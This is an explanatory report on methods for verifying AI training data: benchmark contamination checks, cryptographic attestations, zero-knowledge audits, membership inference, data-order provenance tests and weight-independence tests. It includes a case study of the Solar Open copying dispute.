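Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions for comparing models. If a model has trained on the questions, its score may overstate its ability, so developers often want to show that their training data didn't contain those questions. Suppose one question is "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:25. How many minutes does the journey take?"

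| What the training data contains | Would a search for the exact text find it? |
|---|---|
| The same question, word for word | Yes |
| "How many minutes is a trip from 9:40 to 11:25?" | No |
| A German translation with the answer | No |
| The same question with different times | No, though many people would consider this fair practice |

A company could paraphrase an entire benchmark, train on the result, and still prove that the original questions were not in its training data. A model can also be trained on paraphrased questions by accident if the data includes websites where people discuss the questions in their own words.

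The recorder in *Training Witnesses* hashes short, overlapping runs of tokens, so each question doesn't have to be a separate item. The system's example code uses runs of 32 tokens. The train question has only about 22, so a verifier couldn't look up that question alone.

A longer question is searchable but still easy to disguise. A question of 60 tokens contains 29 overlapping runs of 32, all of which include the 30th token, so replacing that token with a synonym changes all 29 hashes. Using shorter runs would make disguising a question harder, but would also match ordinary phrases unrelated to the benchmark more often.

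The other checks a verifier can make depend on what the trainer has released. If the data are open, the verifier can compare every declared batch with the signed tape. This can reveal both undeclared additions and declared data that the trainer left out. The verifier can also read the data and look for paraphrases and translations.

If only the weights are open, the verifier can search the tape for text they already have, such as a benchmark, but can't list everything else the model trained on. The project's leaderboard website helps a little by comparing the hashes with known datasets. It shows what percentage of the text matched and which datasets the matches came from. The unmatched text could be licensed news or medical records.

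If the model is available only through an online service, an outsider can't make either check, because they have no weights to compare with the tape.

### Counting hidden records

A trainer may be willing to prove something about its data without showing anyone the data. For example, a hospital buying a diagnostic model may want proof that about half the patients in the training data were women. Duddu, Das and colleagues call such a proof distributional attestation in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023).

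In their cryptographic version, the trainer splits every value into two random-looking shares and sends them to two independent servers. Here is a small example in which numbers wrap around at 100, so 101 becomes 1:

```
                     server A     server B     sum
woman, recorded as 1       37           64     101 → 1
man, recorded as 0         82           18     100 → 0
total                119 → 19           82     101 → 1 woman
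```

Neither server can tell who is a woman, but their totals together give the right count. The servers also retrain the model on the same shares. Otherwise, the trainer could submit a balanced dataset unrelated to the model.

The count needed only about 0.01 GB of communication. Retraining needed 229 to 1,438 GB and took 18 to 35 minutes, even though the models were small. The data stay secret only if the two servers don't combine their shares.

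Duddu and colleagues tried to avoid this overhead by estimating the proportion from the model's weights. This worked well when the data contained only men or only women. But when the proportion of women was close to half, the test accepted only 13% of the models it should have, with the rate of wrong acceptances fixed at 5%. They therefore suggest using the test as a quick first check and letting trainers whose models fail request the cryptographic version.

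The paper quotes the European Parliament's proposed AI Act, which called for "appropriate statistical properties" in the data for high-risk systems. A regulator would still have to turn that phrase into a required proportion and decide which population the data should match. If the company recorded men as women, the servers would also count them as women.

### Asking other questions about hidden data

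*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which adds audits to a proof of training and lets an auditor ask a much wider range of questions. The auditor can propose any calculation on the committed data and weights, and the trainer then publishes the result with a proof that it is correct.

One test was a copyright check on 1,020 photographs of flowers. The trainer converted each photograph into a list of numbers describing its features, then proved that none was too similar to the copyright holder's picture. The check cost $108, or about 10 cents per photograph. At that price, checking a billion items would cost about $100 million, as much as some large training runs cost.

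A similar check on text might catch the paraphrased train question, and perhaps the translation if the features captured meaning in both languages. The flower test doesn't show how well this would work. The auditor and trainer would also have to agree on a similarity threshold, because a low one would flag thousands of ordinary problems about trains and a high one would miss a careful paraphrase.

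The auditor could instead use ZkAudit to run a classifier that detects medical records. If the dataset contained a million such records and the classifier missed 1% of them, 10,000 would go unnoticed. The company might also rewrite its records until the classifier no longer flagged them. The auditor can make this harder by keeping the classifier secret until the company has committed to its data.

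The trainer can refuse a question, and probably would if the answer revealed too much. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give the extreme example of an audit that publishes the training data. Someone who asks narrow questions about thousands of different texts could also gradually work out what is in the dataset. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and it doesn't protect against data poisoned before the commitment.

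### Licence rules and quotas

Akgül and colleagues build the rules into the training proof. The commitment to each example covers its text and labels for its source, licence, subject and the software that prepared it. Before training, the trainer publishes the hash of a manifest listing the permitted licences and a quota for each subject. In one set of quotas, an epoch could include up to 12,000 general examples, 900 on finance and 600 on medicine.

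The proof shows that the total for each subject stayed within its quota, without revealing which examples the trainer used. In the researchers' test, an attacker who tried to identify those examples from the proofs did no better than guessing. An auditor can also request the total for one subject, such as the number of medical tokens in an epoch, without seeing the examples.

The company in the running example could set its medical quota to zero, label every medical record "general", and still produce a valid proof, because the proof depends on labels the company supplied before making the commitment. Having someone else sign the labels would help. For instance, the publisher could confirm the licence for its own articles, and an independent reviewer could check a random sample of the subject labels.

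| Type of proof | Who defines the property | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional attestation | The verifier or a regulator sets the proportion, and the trainer supplies the labels | Whether the data meet the requirement, and the model's weights |
| ZkAudit | The auditor proposes a calculation, and the trainer can refuse it | The result, the model's architecture and the number of examples |
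| Licence rules and quotas | The trainer writes the manifest and supplies the labels, unless a customer or regulator insists on its own | Whether the run followed the rules, and any totals the trainer agrees to reveal |

### Base models, teachers and fine-tuning

These proofs cover a model's history only from a chosen starting point. ZkAudit starts from random weights or a public pretrained model, and Akgül and colleagues start from the hash of a public base model. Anyone can check that the base model is the one named in the proof, but people outside the company that made it may not know what data it was trained on.

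Suppose the company releases a model with this history:

```
stage                     training data             evidence
1  base model             unknown                   none
2  training on news       committed archive         proof of every step
3  training for chat      answers from model T      proof of every step
4  quantization           committed calibration     exact rebuild
```

The evidence for stages 2 to 4, however good, does not cover stage 1, where the base model may have trained on medical records.

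Distillation, which is training one model on the output of another, called the teacher, exposes another gap in stage 3. The company could train a teacher, T, on its medical records, ask it 100,000 health questions, and commit to the answers as the new model's training data. That dataset might contain no medical records, but the new model could still learn what T had learned from them. Searching the dataset for text from the records would find only passages that T had repeated word for word.

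To close this gap, a verifier needs a training record for T and evidence that T wrote the answers. A proof of inference, such as one from FlashProve, could provide that evidence. If T is another company's commercial service, even an honest trainer may be unable to obtain T's training record. T may also have had teachers of its own, so a model's history can branch like a family tree.

A missing record affects inclusion and exclusion claims differently. If the news publisher wants to know whether its archive was used at all, proof that it was used in stage 2 is enough, even though stage 1 has no record. The hospital needs evidence from every stage and every teacher to establish that its data was not used.

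With this history, the company could honestly tell the hospital only that the company's own datasets contained no medical records, provided someone had inspected them. It would have to add that the training data of the base model and model T are unknown. Only the developers of those two models can supply the missing training records, and only if they kept adequate evidence when they trained them.

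## What tests on the finished weights can show

If the developers of the base model and model T kept no records, the models' weights may be the only evidence left. Anyone who can download a model, or in some cases just query it, can test it without the developer's cooperation. These tests check for signs that the model was trained on a particular text, was trained on data in a particular order, or started from another model's weights.

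### Has the model seen this text?

Membership inference means working out whether a given text was in a model's training data. Like Choi and colleagues' recent-data test, it relies on models doing slightly better on text they have trained on. The tester calculates a score, such as the model's average error on the text, and compares it with a threshold. But the tester has only the finished weights, and the model may have trained on the text months earlier, so this advantage may have faded.

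Researchers rate these tests by their AUC, the chance that a random training text gets a higher score than a random text from outside the training data. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, ran 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. They chose outside texts that shared few 13-token sequences with that data, then picked training texts with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar quality and dates.

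The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68. Given one training text and one outside text, such a test would mistake the outside text for the training text about a third of the time. Zlib, one of the two best, dates from 2021 and adjusts the model's error for how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Methods from 2025 did no better. CAMIA scored 0.65, or 0.68 when the researchers trained it on labelled examples, and MIA-Tuner scored 0.55. The tests did slightly better on larger models, but the improvement almost stopped at 13 billion weights.

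The type of text made a much bigger difference:

| Training text | Average AUC of the more effective tests |
|---|---|
| GSM8K maths problems with step-by-step solutions | 0.90 |
| GSM8K maths problems | 0.88 |
| General web pages | 0.62 |
| Stack Overflow questions and answers | 0.61 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 |

On OLMo 3, a newer model family, the five best membership inference tests scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on GSM8K. GSM8K is a benchmark, so membership inference may be more useful for finding benchmark questions in training data than for finding news articles.

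A high score can be misleading if the two groups of texts differ in other ways. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the groups, the AUC of individual tests changed by up to 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the AUC rose by 0.29 for the simplest error-based test and fell by 0.31 for Zlib. Some earlier benchmarks compared Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023, so a test could do well just by detecting the date. A news publisher that compared its old archive with this month's articles would have the same problem.

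It can be unclear whether a text counts as part of the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with text inside it. A paraphrased medical record may keep the sensitive details but no longer match the original.

### Disputing a positive result

Suppose a test suggests that the company trained on one of the hospital's records, and the company denies it. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, showed how the company could use data forging to support its denial with an alternative training record:

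1. The company takes the record of its real run, including the batches and weights.
2. At each step that used the disputed example, it draws 200 random batches from the rest of the dataset.
3. It chooses the batch whose gradient is closest to the original and puts it in the record.
4. It leaves all the other steps unchanged.

Replaying this record gives almost the same weights, even though the record never includes the disputed example. Kong and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with up to 5.75 million weights. They report valid alternative records for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A record counted as valid only if replaying it produced weights close to the originals and membership tests gave the same result on both models.

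The method fails for unusual examples, because no combination of other examples has nearly the same effect on the weights. The company could therefore deny training on a routine blood test more easily than on a one-of-a-kind case history.

Whether the denial holds up also depends on how closely the verifier checks. Kong and colleagues' method replaces whole batches, and Suliman and colleagues found that this causes errors far larger than honest noise, so a verifier who had measured the noise would reject the record. The company could instead replace only the disputed example in each batch, which is harder to notice, especially in bfloat16. But if it had logged its batch hashes during training, neither kind of substitute would match them.

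Without such a log or a careful replay, the hospital has only a statistical score, and the company has a plausible alternative account of the training. But that account shows at most that the company could have produced nearly the same model without the hospital's record, not that it did.

### Traces of the data order

A tester can get much stronger evidence by combining many texts whose order in training was random. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for developers who suspect that somebody has built on their model. Later training weakens a model's memory of earlier texts without completely removing it, which is why the title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment that has been erased and reused.

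The developer takes a sample of its own training texts and measures how probable the suspect model finds each one. If the suspect model came from the developer's model, texts from later in training should tend to have higher probabilities. The test measures this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Here is an example with five texts, where rank 5 is the most probable:

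```
position in training      1    2    3    4    5
rank by probability       2    1    3    5    4
squared difference        1    1    0    1    1     total 4

correlation  =  1 - (6 × 4) / (5 × (5² - 1))  =  0.8
```

Real correlations are usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. The result is a p-value, the chance of getting a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the models were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.01, the p-value would be about 0.16 for 10,000 texts, which is weak evidence, but around 10⁻²³ for a million. The calculation is valid whatever the texts contain, because an unrelated model's probabilities don't depend on how the developer shuffled its data.

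Kuditipudi and colleagues tested models based on Pythia and OLMo, two families with public data orders:

| Suspect model | Text used in the test | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 29 models fine-tuned from Pythia | 100,000 tokens each | At most 10⁻⁸ for 25 of them |
| 12 models fine-tuned from OLMo | 5 million tokens each | Below 10⁻⁴ for all, and below 10⁻¹³ for nine |
| OLMo 7B after 544 billion more tokens of training | 64 million tokens | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
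| OLMo-1.7 7B after 2.3 trillion more tokens of training | 256 million tokens | Below 10⁻⁴ |

The four Pythia exceptions were all among the smallest models tested. Three of them had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fine-tuning that hid their origin had reduced their quality.

Some texts are easier to predict than others. Subtracting an unrelated model's scores removes much of this variation, which cut the amount of text needed to about a tenth. The test also works when a service returns only the predicted tokens and not their probabilities.

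Testing text that a model has already written is much harder. One version counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data. Even for an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and fell to 0.00026 only with 19.2 million. Another version repeats the last part of training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. It needs only a few hundred tokens, but most of the experiments used models with just 3 million weights.

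The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of EleutherAI's pythia-2.8b-deduped. The model is supposed to have trained on a dataset with duplicates removed. The test instead linked it to the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. This may well have been an honest mix-up, but the same test could expose a company that lied about which of two datasets it used.

To check a trainer's own claims, the verifier needs to know that the trainer fixed a random document order before training. Otherwise, the trainer could sort its documents by the probability the finished model assigns them and present the result as the training order. A commitment to the order, made before the first training step, would prevent this. The trainer must also reveal at least some of the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a secretive developer could disclose just the relative order of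 its Wikipedia articles.

### Did two models start from the same weights?

A tester can compare two models' weights directly, without any training data, when both models are available to download. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from independent random weights.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which calculate intermediate values. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's output, so their order is arbitrary. It comes from the random starting weights, and ordinary fine-tuning preserves it. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units have the same positions:

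```
unit in model A                    1    2    3    4    5
best match in a fine-tuned copy    1    2    3    4    5     correlation 1
best match in an unrelated model   4    1    5    3    2     correlation -0.2
```

The tester calculates a p-value for each layer and combines them. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, and the test correctly identified all 69 related pairs. Llemma, for example, had trained on 750 billion tokens since starting from Llama 2, but the p-value was still below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer's usual number format. Comparing the models' answers was much less reliable. CodeLlama is based on Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models did.

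A cheat can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another version for layers where two sets of weights feed the same units. Anyone who shuffles one set must shuffle the other the same way, or the model stops working properly. The test matches each set separately and checks whether the two matchings agree. It also works on models with different architectures, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

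This version doesn't give exact p-values, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. It still recognised that a model was based on Llama 2 after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

Two models count as independent in these tests if they trained on identical data but started from different random weights, or if one trained on the other's answers. The company could therefore train its model on answers from model T and still pass an independence test against T.

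### The dispute over Solar Open

Asia Business Daily's *"National AI" Upstage Sola Open Surpasses China's DeepSeek in Performance* reported that Upstage, a start-up in Seoul, had developed its Solar Open model entirely from scratch. In January 2026, Upstage faced allegations that it had copied GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Park (2026), writing for KoreaTechDesk, reported that Upstage denied this and defended the model at a public verification session.

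Part of the technical argument concerned LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the values that pass between a model's layers. Training programs usually set these parameters to 1 at the start, and many stay fairly close to it. This makes one common measure, cosine similarity, a poor test of copying. Here are two invented sets of parameters:

```
model A     1.0    1.2    0.9    1.1
model B     1.1    0.9    1.2    1.0

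cosine similarity     0.98
correlation          -1
```

The cosine similarity is high because all the numbers are close to 1. But wherever one model's value is above average, the other's is below it, so the correlation is as negative as possible.

*solar vs glm*, a code repository about the dispute, also reports a correlation of about 1.0 between GLM and INTELLECT, which was derived from GLM, and about 0.02 for Phi, an independent model. It still concludes that LayerNorm parameters alone can't settle whether one model came from another, and recommends comparing the directions of the main weights or the models' internal representations.

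Zhu and colleagues' test for different architectures would suit this kind of dispute. A p-value close to zero would be strong evidence that Solar Open contained weights from GLM. An ordinary p-value would count against copying from GLM, but wouldn't rule out some other base model. They applied their simpler test to another contested model, Miqu-70B, which had leaked from Mistral. The p-value was again below 10⁻³⁰⁷, which confirmed that Miqu came from Llama 2 70B.

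A developer accused of copying can also offer its starting weights and early checkpoints for a replay, preferably ones whose hashes it published before the accusation.

Even convincing evidence about the weights would not settle where the training data came from. Asia Business Daily reports that Upstage used synthetic data to make up for a shortage of Korean text. If another company's model generated some of that text, an independence test wouldn't reveal it.

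### Claims the weights can contradict or support

| Claim | What would contradict it | What a favourable result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We trained from scratch" | Weights closely related to a known model's | The model didn't start from the models tested | An unknown base model, or training on another model's answers |
| "We used this dataset in this order" | A strong match with a different dataset's order | The model, or one it came from, trained on this data | Additional data |
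| "We didn't use this text" | A high membership score, especially for an unusual text | Very little | A text that left no measurable trace |
| "We used nothing else" | Evidence of any undeclared text or model | Nothing | Everything the verifier didn't test |

Each test needs something to compare the model with, such as a text, a data order or another set of weights, so a verifier who doesn't know about the medical records can't test for them. Passing a test on the declared data also doesn't rule out undeclared data. *Training Witnesses* makes this point about tests based on memorisation, where a model can show all the expected traces of its declared data and still have trained on something more.

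A low score also does not show that a text is absent from the training data. OLMo 2 was trained on the academic papers in Shi and colleagues' study, yet the better tests performed no better than guessing on average. A hospital whose records the company never used could therefore get the same result as one whose records it used in every epoch.
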